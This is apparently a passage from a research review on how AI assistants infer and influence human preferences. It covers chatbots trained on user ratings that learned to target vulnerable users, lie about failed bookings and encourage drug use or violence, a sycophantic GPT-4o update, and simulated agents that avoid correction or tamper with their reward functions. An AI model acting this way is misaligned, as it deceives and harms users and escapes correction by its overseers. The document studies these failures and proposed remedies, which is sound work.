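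Peysakhovich placed simulated dieters with ψ = 5 on a grid with one doughnut and one smoothie. Dieters who started close to the doughnut ate it, while those who started in the far corner walked around it to reach the smoothie, and one version of the dieter kept well away from it. Peysakhovich gave 50 routes and the true discount factors to a learner that assumed a single rational planner. The learner still inferred that the dieters liked doughnuts, because its model allowed no other explanation for eating them.

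A learner with the correct two-system model found that only the impulsive system liked the snacks. However, the results depended on whether the learner assumed that the impulsive system foresees that the deliberate one will overrule it later. A learner that assumed this foresight ranked the snacks correctly for dieters with and without it, but one that assumed no foresight ranked them incorrectly for dieters who had it.

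Peysakhovich argues that the rational-planner error, which lies in one false Q as in the pantry, would lead to harmful help. A designer who relied on that learner would conclude that the dieter prefers a doughnut to nothing, although the deliberate system values the doughnut at −1. He did not simulate an assistant that acted on this mistake. His claim of harm also depends on a normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong described, that the deliberate system's reward is the dieter's true one.

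### Changing P and Q separately

Other experiments change only the inference model. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, a learner that assumed the right type of bias often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, even without knowing the bias's exact strength. This fits the more favourable sensitivity theorems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) uses real behaviour to infer both a reward function and how far ahead people plan in each situation. Its method imitated people better than a standard one but learned a reward function consistent with the standard one's, so better prediction did little to change the estimate of what people wanted.

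Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, changed only the prediction model. A person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood but had an 80 per cent chance of collapsing, so it earned 21 on average. A robot that assumed Boltzmann rationality expected people to build the unstable tower, but most chose the stable one. A model from behavioural economics that allows for people's dislike of risk predicted their choices much better. Participants finished the task more efficiently with a robot that used this model, and they preferred working with that robot. The robot already knew what each tower was worth, so it did not have to infer a reward function and could not use a better P to exploit a false Q.

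Two studies come closer to separating the model used to infer what people want from the model used to predict their reactions. In Armstrong and colleagues' simulation, a child kept the same learning rule while the researchers changed what the parents would say, but the rule was written by hand and was not a model of human behaviour. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares language-model assistants trained with different simulated users and different sources of reward. It measures whether the assistants' answers meet a checklist, not whether the assistants steer the user.

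No published experiment appears to vary P and Q independently and measure how the AI treats people. Changing one at a time can miss the problem, because in the heroin example the AI gives the drug in only one of the four combinations of accurate and false models, when P is accurate and Q is false.

Laidlaw and colleagues' design could be adapted to test all four. Researchers could train the human-action output on one simulated person and the goal output on another, then compare the points the assistant predicts it will earn with the points it earns on the real blueprint. The assistant would also need a way to change what people do without changing what they want, such as the warning about slippery ground in Shaheen and colleagues' trial.

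## Evidence from language models trained on people's feedback

Companies that train chatbots on feedback rarely build an explicit model of how users will react. They collect ratings of the chatbot's answers, treat those ratings as evidence of what people want, and adjust the chatbot in whatever way raises them.

### Ratings as evidence and as a target

In standard RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is a program that gives each answer a number, r. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

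probability of preferring A to B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is Boltzmann rationality for two options with β = 1, so it serves as Q. It treats each comparison as a sincere preference with some random error. If nine in ten raters prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model scores A about 2.2 units (ln 9) higher than B, whether A is better or those raters were fooled.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some companies also train on ratings from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down. No part of this process has to predict how people will react. If people approve of flattery more than frankness, enough trial and error will lead the model to flatter them, just as planning with an accurate P would.

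Suppose a chatbot can't reserve a table because the restaurant's booking system is down. If it admits this, 30 per cent of users give a thumbs-up. If it says it has booked the table, 90 per cent do, because they can't see the error. The designer scores a thumbs-up as 1 and anything else as 0, assuming that people approve of answers that serve them. If that were true, a false confirmation might earn approval 10 per cent of the time. But training uses people's actual ratings, so the lie scores 0.9 on average and the admission scores 0.3. In Taylor's formula, the users' actual responses replace P, and the designer's interpretation of a thumbs-up comes from Q.

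The analogy is closest when a chatbot keeps learning from fresh ratings. In standard RLHF, engineers usually fit the reward model first and then hold it fixed. The same model both interprets ratings and predicts them, so the fault is a misspecified model rather than a mismatch between two models, as in Lang and colleagues' deceptive inflation. Training may also produce answers that the reward model overrates but no person would like, which exploits the reward model without manipulating anyone.

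Trial and error also differs from planning. The heroin AI could work out beforehand that the drug would produce a convenient answer, whereas a chatbot learns to manipulate only if it happens to produce a manipulative reply and gets a good rating for it. The chatbot also needn't have any estimate of what the user wants, so there may be no posterior for it to steer. Experiments on such chatbots can show whether training on ratings leads to manipulation, but none of those below tests whether a system with an explicit P and a different Q would exploit the difference.

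### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from users that were all simulated by language models. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. The same model simulated most of the users, but GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings in one of the four settings.

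The researchers trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two answers to the same question. In each round, the latest version of the chatbot talked to users, and the researchers selected the conversations with the best and worst ratings. KTO then made replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated ones less likely. This method counts a well-rated conversation as a good example, without using a Bradley–Terry reward model.

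| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking help | Not hearing that a booking had failed | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened or cast doubt on the plan |
| Advice on a risky step | A good experience after taking it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took it |
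| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The chatbot almost always behaved well at the start, apart from some lapses in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

The advice setting is closest to the heroin example. In one conversation, a transplant patient is thinking of skipping a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The trained chatbot suggests taking a break from it, and the patient skips the dose and reports feeling free and liberated. The researchers had designed these users to have a good experience after the harmful choice, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot's advice therefore helps to cause the approval that training rewards.

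In the first setting, Williams and colleagues accepted that many people would rather hear a hard truth than be encouraged to do something they know is harmful, so they made only some users "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful replies. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest properly. In one example, a chef called Mateo says he has been shouting at his staff and snapping at his wife. When the chatbot's notes described him as independent, it praised him for facing the problem and offered to help him find the causes. When the notes described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

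Critics objected that the notes told the chatbot whom it could manipulate. Micah Carroll, joint first author of the paper, agreed that this was a poor design choice. But he argued that it probably didn't help the chatbot learn to manipulate, since a safety-trained model is initially more careful with someone described as gullible. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, chatbots could also identify them from arbitrary traits, from small differences in their first messages, or from their behaviour in a second exchange, though this was a little harder in some versions.

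Williams and colleagues also let chatbots reason privately before answering. Some of the reasoning looked like a strategy for influencing the user, but most noticeably, the chatbots twisted the facts to justify whatever answer training had rewarded. This is weak evidence that they explicitly predicted the user's reaction, because a chatbot can learn to justify a rewarded answer without predicting why the user will like it.

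### Safeguards that missed the problem

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to 75 per cent of the data consist of such examples. But it improved the chatbots' scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the safeguard had worked.

The tests, which measured toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), often missed the problem. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original. The test questions didn't contain the cues that set off its harmful behaviour.

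A second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, which often helped, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the chatbot lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a film festival pass but was worried about reading subtitles. After an error in the booking system, the chatbot trained on filtered conversations agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. This was harder to detect as harmful with the filter than a false confirmation.

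How far these results apply to real users depends on how many of them would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough, since models can learn to target it. They also cite a study by Wen and co-authors, in which training on feedback made language models better at misleading real people. Carroll later pointed readers to a post questioning that study's evidence. A critic concluded that a chatbot's users should not be the ones who rate it. Carroll replied that some weaknesses, such as not seeing everything the chatbot did, affect paid raters too. But a chatbot usually has no information about its paid raters, so it can't tailor its behaviour to each of them.

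### Asking people after the outcome

Someone who buys a television on a chatbot's advice usually rates the advice before the television arrives, so the rating depends on the buyer's expectations, which the chatbot has just influenced. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing raters a simulated outcome first. A simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model is used to check whether the product meets the customer's needs, and the rater then compares the chatbots' service.

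The simulation of the outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product, so an over-optimistic description no longer raises the rating by raising expectations. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's words don't influence the simulation's errors.

Customers' satisfaction rose during training on immediate ratings, while the real value of their choices fell. One chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it, when neither did. A chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had it.

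The ratings used for training came from a language model, but Liang and colleagues tested the trained chatbots with 200 people. Participants chose which questions to ask, read replies prepared in advance and decided whether to buy a product. They rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their needs. A choice scored −1 if the product didn't meet their needs, 0 if they bought nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

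| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. Hindsight makes the usual interpretation of a rating more accurate, so it corrects part of Q. Hindsight works well for televisions because the customer's needs stay the same and the outcome soon becomes clear.

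It would work less well for the transplant patient, who felt fine just after skipping the medicine. Feedback at that point would still favour the bad advice, and only a simulation long enough to include any harm to the organ could correct that feedback. The heroin AI already has a kind of hindsight, since it asks people what they think after they have had the drug. When an action changes a person's judgement, their later rating can be less reliable than an earlier one.

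### Simulated users and real ones

These experiments used language models as users because experiments with real people are expensive and, in the more harmful settings, might be unethical. A simulated user can serve both purposes of a human model by reacting to the chatbot and rating it. If it does both badly, its reactions and ratings may be consistent with each other but differ from those of real people.

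Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared real and simulated users on τ-bench, which tests an AI agent on customer-service tasks such as changing an order or booking a flight. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customers in 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the tasks easier because they gave information too readily and rarely got annoyed. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its turns, compared with 15 per cent for people.

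Simulated ratings had different errors. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and was more willing to use it again, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had finished the task. Of the models in the paper's main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku came closest to people's ratings but was furthest from their style of conversation. Milli and Dragan similarly found that the model that better predicted people's behaviour was not the better one for inferring their goals.

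Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report a larger gap. An agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 82.4 to 84.4 per cent of the customers played by leading commercial models, against 63.6 per cent of real ones. Zhou and colleagues obtained the same figure for real customers with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If both figures come from the same conversations, part of the larger gap is due to a better agent rather than easier simulated customers.

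An average can also hide errors that cancel out. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks so that an agent working with simulated customers succeeded half the time overall. With participants in the United States, it succeeded nearly as often, 45.2 per cent of the time. But on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with the simulator, it succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time with people. The simulator's average error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points).

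*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of user simulator affects what an assistant learns. The researchers trained copies of one small model with different simulators, keeping the judges and the training method the same. One simulator was a language model told to act like a user, and another was the same language model after further training on messages from real users. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants.

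The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator had earned higher scores from the judges during training, but people preferred it to the original only 50.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1 per cent of the time over the original and 57.3 per cent over the one trained with the role-playing simulator. So an assistant can learn to do well with a simulated person without becoming more useful to real people.

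Phan and colleagues trained their own user simulator to show 13 awkward habits found in real conversations, such as leaving requirements unstated or changing them midway. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with nine simulators not used to train either group, though all nine were language models rather than people.

These findings leave it unclear whether simulations exaggerate or understate manipulation. A simulated user who is too easy to please may reward a lie that a real user would challenge. But a simulated user may also lack some of the weaknesses that a chatbot could exploit in a person. Nobody has measured how the errors in these simulators would change the results of Williams and colleagues.

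### A judge that knows the goal

The study of the Minecraft assistant ends with a proposal for training language models using assistance games. One language model would play a user with a particular task. Another would know the task and judge whether the assistant had completed it. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to reduce the incentive for deception, because an assistant that fooled the user would still get a low score from the judge. They did not test the proposal.

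Unlike in training on users' ratings, the user's replies serve as evidence about the goal, not as the score. In the restaurant example, a judge given the information that no table was booked scores the false confirmation 0, however pleased the user is. But if the judge checks only whether the assistant booked a table, an honest admission also scores 0. To favour honesty, the description of the goal would have to include something like "or tell the user, so that they can book elsewhere".

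The judge also needs information about what happened outside the conversation. Otherwise, a false confirmation may mislead it as easily as the user. For programming tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing the judge with tests of the finished program, which are hidden from the user. This would reward an assistant for fixing errors that the user hadn't noticed, but there is no such test for personal advice.

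Suh and colleagues' training resembled this proposal, because their judges saw a description of what the user wanted but the assistant didn't see it. Training with the role-playing user still didn't improve results with real people, so a judge that knows the goal doesn't make up for an unrealistic user. Suh and colleagues didn't measure deception, so the main claim for the design remains untested. Their judges' knowledge was also second-hand, because a language model wrote each description by summarising a recorded conversation. Writing such a summary means inferring wants from behaviour, which needs its own Q.

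### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions as well as flattering people. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

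The update included several changes, one of which was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that in some cases the chatbot's memory of a user made sycophancy worse. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

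Tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results. User trials like this are poor at catching sycophancy because they measure success partly by users' approval, which is also what the model was trained to get.

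This is the best evidence here that the problem can reach real users, but it is evidence only of sycophancy, which came from a combination of changes. OpenAI did not report that the model had predicted users' reactions or picked out vulnerable people, as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues did.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people later regret. But an AI that plans for long-term satisfaction also has more to gain from changing what satisfies people, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm than with one or two steps. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence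 about what better methods would do.

### How far a chatbot can move people

An AI can gain from influencing people's answers only if it can influence them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this ability in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

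The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can supply quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Changing people's minds with relevant facts isn't necessarily manipulation. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, so the experiments measure what a model can do on request, not what it would learn to do for better ratings.

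Results like these could help an engineer build P, because they show how people's answers change after different conversations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments, 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI. If a system asked for people's views at that point and took the answers as what they had wanted all along, its Q would leave out the effect of its own arguments. With an accurate P, it could then choose the arguments that produced the most convenient answers. The AI in these experiments did not have to infer people's preferences, so it had no such Q to exploit.

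## Proposed remedies and their costs

A designer could repair such a system by correcting Q, restricting what P may take into account, or removing Q. Everitt and Hutter's rule, which allows only actions after which the two models agree, forbids the heroin but leaves a false Q in place. The proposals below try to do more.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

If Q leaves out the effect of the drug, the obvious remedy is to add it and use the corrected model for forecasting too. De Peuter and Kaski (2023) built a similar assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*. Its model of the person has two sets of unknowns, ω for what the person wants and θ for their biases. The model gives the probability π̂(a | s, a′; θ, ω) that the person takes action a in situation s after hearing advice a′. The assistant uses π̂ both to forecast the effect of its advice and to update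 its beliefs about ω and θ together when it sees what the person does, so P and Q are the same.

In the heroin example, θ could stand for whether heroin makes everybody who takes it say "I like it". Suppose the AI thinks there is an even chance that it does, and that otherwise reports are 80 per cent reliable as before. The AI forecasts "I like it" with probability 0.72, and hearing this raises its estimate only from 0.40 to 0.50, which makes giving the drug worth 0. After the other answer, giving the drug is still worth −3.57, so the overall score is 0.72 × 0 − 0.28 × 3.57 = −1. Any other probability for θ also gives −1, because the forecast and the interpretation change together.

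The designer still has to think of the bias and give it a sensible prior. If everyone on heroin praises it, their praise fits two explanations equally well: the drug determines their answer, or everyone likes heroin. Distinguishing them requires a normative assumption. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) similarly note that in assistance games the designer has to specify Q, and that the usual choice, Boltzmann rationality, does not describe answers that the AI has tampered with.

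De Peuter and Kaski tested their assistant on simulated people. In one task, the person picks sights for a day trip from a list of 100. About half the simulated people had an anchoring bias, which made them refuse to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Over 75 runs, an assistant that inferred whether the person had this bias did significantly better after 11 interactions than assistants that assumed everybody or nobody had it. In the other task, simulated managers who over- or underestimated demand had to stock three products. They scored 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with advice. A program that knew the true reward function and made every decision itself scored 187.6.

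Better inference explains only part of this. In the day-trip task, the assistant also beat systems that inferred what the person wanted and then took over. De Peuter and Kaski thought the difference in inferred rewards was too small to explain the gap. They gave more weight to people's ability to turn down bad advice. In their model, someone offered an action worth one unit less than their own choice accepts it with probability 1/(1 + e^β), which is 27 per cent at β = 1 and 5 per cent at β = 3. A bias that makes people follow bad advice would remove this protection.

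The simulated people also behaved according to the kind of model the assistant assumed, so the experiments do not show what happens when that model is wrong. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant could use a highly accurate model to exploit people's biases and weaken their control.

### Modelling what evaluators believe

Some feedback is misleading because people are mistaken about what the AI did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters approved because they thought it was holding the ball. Lang and Forré propose treating the approval as a response to what the raters believed they saw. The system would then learn that people like grasping, whereas standard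 training would teach it that they like the hand being in front of the ball.

In one proposed remedy, the designer describes each episode by a list of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", and assumes that its value is the sum of the features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. The person's feedback follows the same formula but uses the strengths the person believes the features have. If the designer knows those beliefs, each rating becomes an equation for the unknown likings. Suppose grasping is worth g and hovering is worth h. A rating of 1 for a video that looks like a grasp gives g = 1 and leaves h unknown. If a second video shows the gap between the hand and the ball and gets a rating of 0, then h = 0. A belief model is complete when no such ambiguity remains about the value of any possible episode.

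No designer will know exactly what people believe, or even which features they think in. Lang and Forré therefore require only "belief model covering". One model covers another if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the other allows. For example, suppose a person cares about how many pieces of fruit are in a bowl, and the designer's model counts apples and pears separately. The designer's model covers the person's if its two believed counts always add up to the number the person believes. If the designer's model is also complete, the designer can use it in place of the true one and infer the same values.

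The extra detail makes completeness harder to achieve. If every bowl the person rates has as many apples as pears, the ratings are enough for a model that counts total fruit. They are not enough for a model that counts apples and pears separately, because they don't determine how much of the value comes from each, so that model can't be used to value a bowl of apples alone. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from large pretrained models, whose internal features may be rich enough to translate into human ones. Their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

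Whether the method would stop the AI from giving people heroin depends on what the drug does. If it makes people wrongly believe that heroin is harmless, their praise shows that they like harmless pleasure, but the AI's estimate for heroin stays at 0.40, and giving the drug has a score of −1. If the drug changes what people value, the AI misreads their praise, because the method assumes that what a person likes stays fixed while their beliefs vary.

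### Asking what the person would have said

A designer can avoid interpreting a drugged answer by using the answer the person would have given without the drug. Armstrong and colleagues explain this counterfactual approach with an AI that must maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what someone wrote there an hour ago, the AI can't change it. If it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write the reward function itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the AI on, the AI can still write a note but has no reason to, because its note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

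To apply this to any learning process, the designer chooses a default policy π and works out what the process would have concluded if the AI had followed it. In each possible environment μ,

P(r | μ) = Σ P(history | π, μ) · P(r | history),

where the sum runs over complete histories. What the AI really does appears nowhere on the right-hand side, so the new process is uninfluenceable even if the old one was riggable.

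For the heroin AI, the default could be to withhold the drug and ask. An accurate P predicts that everyone on heroin will praise it, so what people say on heroin gives no information about what they would say sober, and giving heroin straight away scores −1. If the AI can ask first, it hears "I like it" with probability 0.44 and then gives heroin at a value of 2.27. Otherwise it withholds the drug and scores 0. Asking first has an expected score of 0.44 × 2.27 ≈ +1, so the AI does that.

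The reference agent in the grid experiment with the banker and the doctor used this method. Its default policy was to walk east to the mother, which made her answer the one that counted. The reference agent outscored the standard agent in three of the four set-ups and matched it in the fourth. But Armstrong and colleagues judged both agents by the mother's answer, which their choice of default had made correct. If the default had been to walk west, the father's answer would have counted, and an agent that knew the parents disagreed would have become a doctor instead of a banker. The experiment shows that the method stops an agent from steering its own learning, but it can't show which default a designer should choose.

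Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". The AI also needs to predict events that never happen. Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to do this if the causes of people's feedback are stable and work the same way under the default policy as in reality. In that case, the designer no longer has to specify what a tampered answer means.

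Other problems remain even if the prediction is perfect. The AI still has an incentive to learn the sober answer, and Everitt and colleagues note that an incentive to gain information could lead an AI to interrogate someone by force. The approach also ignores good reasons for changing one's mind. If someone would have refused strawberries had the AI done nothing, the AI would keep treating them as disliking strawberries even after they tried one and loved it. The method also doesn't correct a false reading of ordinary behaviour. Without the pantry, the Doritos owner would still finish the small bags, and a Boltzmann learner would still infer that they wanted to.

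### Planning as if the AI had no influence

Counterfactual learning changes which evidence the AI uses. A designer can instead keep the same evidence and make the AI plan with a forecast in which its actions don't affect people's preferences or reports. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply this to "delicate" states, such as a person's political beliefs. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Their objective scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate state developed as it would have after a default action.

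Treating the person's answer as delicate replaces P(h | a) in Taylor's formula with P(h | default). If the default is to withhold the drug, the AI plans as though people on heroin would say "I like it" with probability 0.44, as sober people do. Giving heroin then scores −1. The forecast used for planning is deliberately false, since the AI may know that everyone who takes the drug will praise it. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hiding an incentive. To remove it, a designer would have to change the situation itself, for instance by taking away the actions that influence people.

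The remedy gives the right result in the heroin case partly because the false forecast happens to equal Q's. Suppose that 70 per cent of sober people say they like heroin, perhaps to seem agreeable, while Q still predicts 44 per cent. The AI then plans with 0.70 for both actions, and giving heroin scores 0.70 × 2.27 − 0.30 × 3.57 = +0.52. The AI no longer has any reason to change people's answers, but it gives them heroin anyway, because a mismatch between Q and the forecast for sober people has the same effect on the score.

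Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way has a reward of 1. The short way has a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. An agent that plans as though the person will stay on the path takes the long way, because under that assumption pushing them would gain it nothing.

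The researchers then made the agent take a random action 10 per cent of the time. Sometimes it pushed the person by accident and then deliberately took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as desirable flexibility. That flexibility is less comforting if the river is replaced by a drug, because an AI that had accidentally got someone addicted would adapt to the addiction and might keep supplying them.

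The method prevents accidents even less well when serving people well also changes them. The objective ignores any reward that an action earns by changing a person's views, but the action still changes them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grew more interested in whatever they were shown. Their objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, and it added less than 15 per cent to training time. But tastes still drifted, even when the recommendations were completely random. Accurate recommendations made them drift faster than random ones because users saw the same topics more often. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard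 to prove.

The simplest version freezes the delicate state at its present value. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that always judges the future by its current reward function, even if that function later changes. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects the function. The agent can also walk over two tiles that alter its reward function. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both objects valuable and collects everything. An agent that judges by its current reward function has no reason to use the tiles, but if it foresees that a correction will change its later behaviour, it avoids the user, like Christiano's delivery robot. If it plans as though it will always keep its current reward function, it neither avoids the user nor uses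 the tiles.

That last agent also has no reason to seek a correction. A heroin AI built this way would judge everything by its present 0.40 and withhold the drug, but it would see no benefit in asking first, although asking was worth +1 to the counterfactual learner. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may leave itself unable to achieve an objective it receives later.

Choosing the default is hard for people as well as for machines. Carroll and colleagues ask what a user's views would have become without a recommender, and whether "without" means a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. If users would have become more polarised anyway, the default includes that polarisation. Some systems are also meant to influence people. A program that picks maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and would be nearly useless if it couldn't plan for this. *AI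 Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* observes that most earlier work tried to remove every incentive to influence people, which doesn't help when a change in someone's preferences is legitimate.

### Doing without an estimate of what people want

If Q is hard to get right, an assistant might do better without it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, meaning how much their actions influence what happens later. It measures empowerment by the mutual information between the person's current action and future states, which is how much knowing the action helps to predict those states. If someone takes each of two actions half the time and each reliably leads to a different outcome, the mutual information is one bit, but it is zero if both lead to the same outcome.

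This assistant could refuse to give heroin without asking anyone what they like. If an addicted person took one of those two actions nine times in ten, the measure would fall from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

The paper proves that, for people with a sufficiently long horizon,

√(empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees some minimum average reward. The proof assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, that they can eventually reach any state, and that their possible reward functions are spread evenly over the states. The average is over all those reward functions, so an assistant could satisfy the bound and still be bad for a particular person. The algorithm itself doesn't need Q, but the argument that it helps people uses a standard one.

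In three layouts of Overcooked, a cooking game, the assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 when it played with a program trained to imitate human players. A method that inferred rewards scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2. An assistant that acted at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3, so the inference method was a weak baseline. The experiments did not include real people.

Empowerment can also conflict with what someone wants. In the paper's example, a couple choose to have a child, which leaves them with fewer choices of holiday, and an assistant shouldn't try to stop them. The paper also measures empowerment by what people actually do. Someone who drinks tea every morning therefore gets zero bits of empowerment from the choice between tea and coffee, however free they are to choose. An assistant could raise this to one bit by talking them into picking at random. So it may still have a reason to manipulate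 people, even though it has no estimate of their preferences to steer.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues keep the assistance game but give the assistant more information. In each of T rounds, the human sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both then see the reward. The researchers measure regret, the amount by which the pair falls short of a benchmark:

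regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned).

For α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, they give efficient algorithms whose regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the human and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the rate improves to T^(1/2). In both cases the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the pair earns at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for many problems thought to be hard.

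The guarantee avoids the difficulty with Q because the assistant observes the reward. A heroin AI that received a reward of −5 whenever it drugged someone who disliked it would soon stop, whatever the person said. But if the assistant observes a thumbs-up instead, the guarantee covers only thumbs-up. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a particular algorithm, which few people would do.

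Preferences may change between rounds, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning can fail if preferences respond to earlier play. With five possible preferences and four signals, an opponent who picks each preference based on the game so far can limit the pair to succeeding in half the rounds, while the best fixed policies would have succeeded in at least 80 per cent. Even the weaker guarantee then fails, because it requires 63 per cent of the best fixed policies' success rate, which is just over half the rounds. A drug that changes what someone wants also breaks the assumption behind the guarantee, although a real person is not an opponent of this kind.

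### Which faults the remedies address

The table applies the three faults to each remedy, assuming that the designer carries it out correctly.

| Remedy | P and Q disagree | One shared model is wrong | Manipulation pays although P and Q agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint inference of preferences and biases | Fixed, because one model does both jobs | Helps with biases the designer included | Not fixed, and a better model may make it easier |
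| Modelling evaluators' beliefs | Fixed only if the AI also forecasts with the corrected model | Helps when the error concerns what people believe | Not fixed |
| Counterfactual learning | Removes the motive to steer answers, but not errors about ordinary ones | Not fixed for ordinary behaviour | Removes the motive to change the preferences that set the reward |
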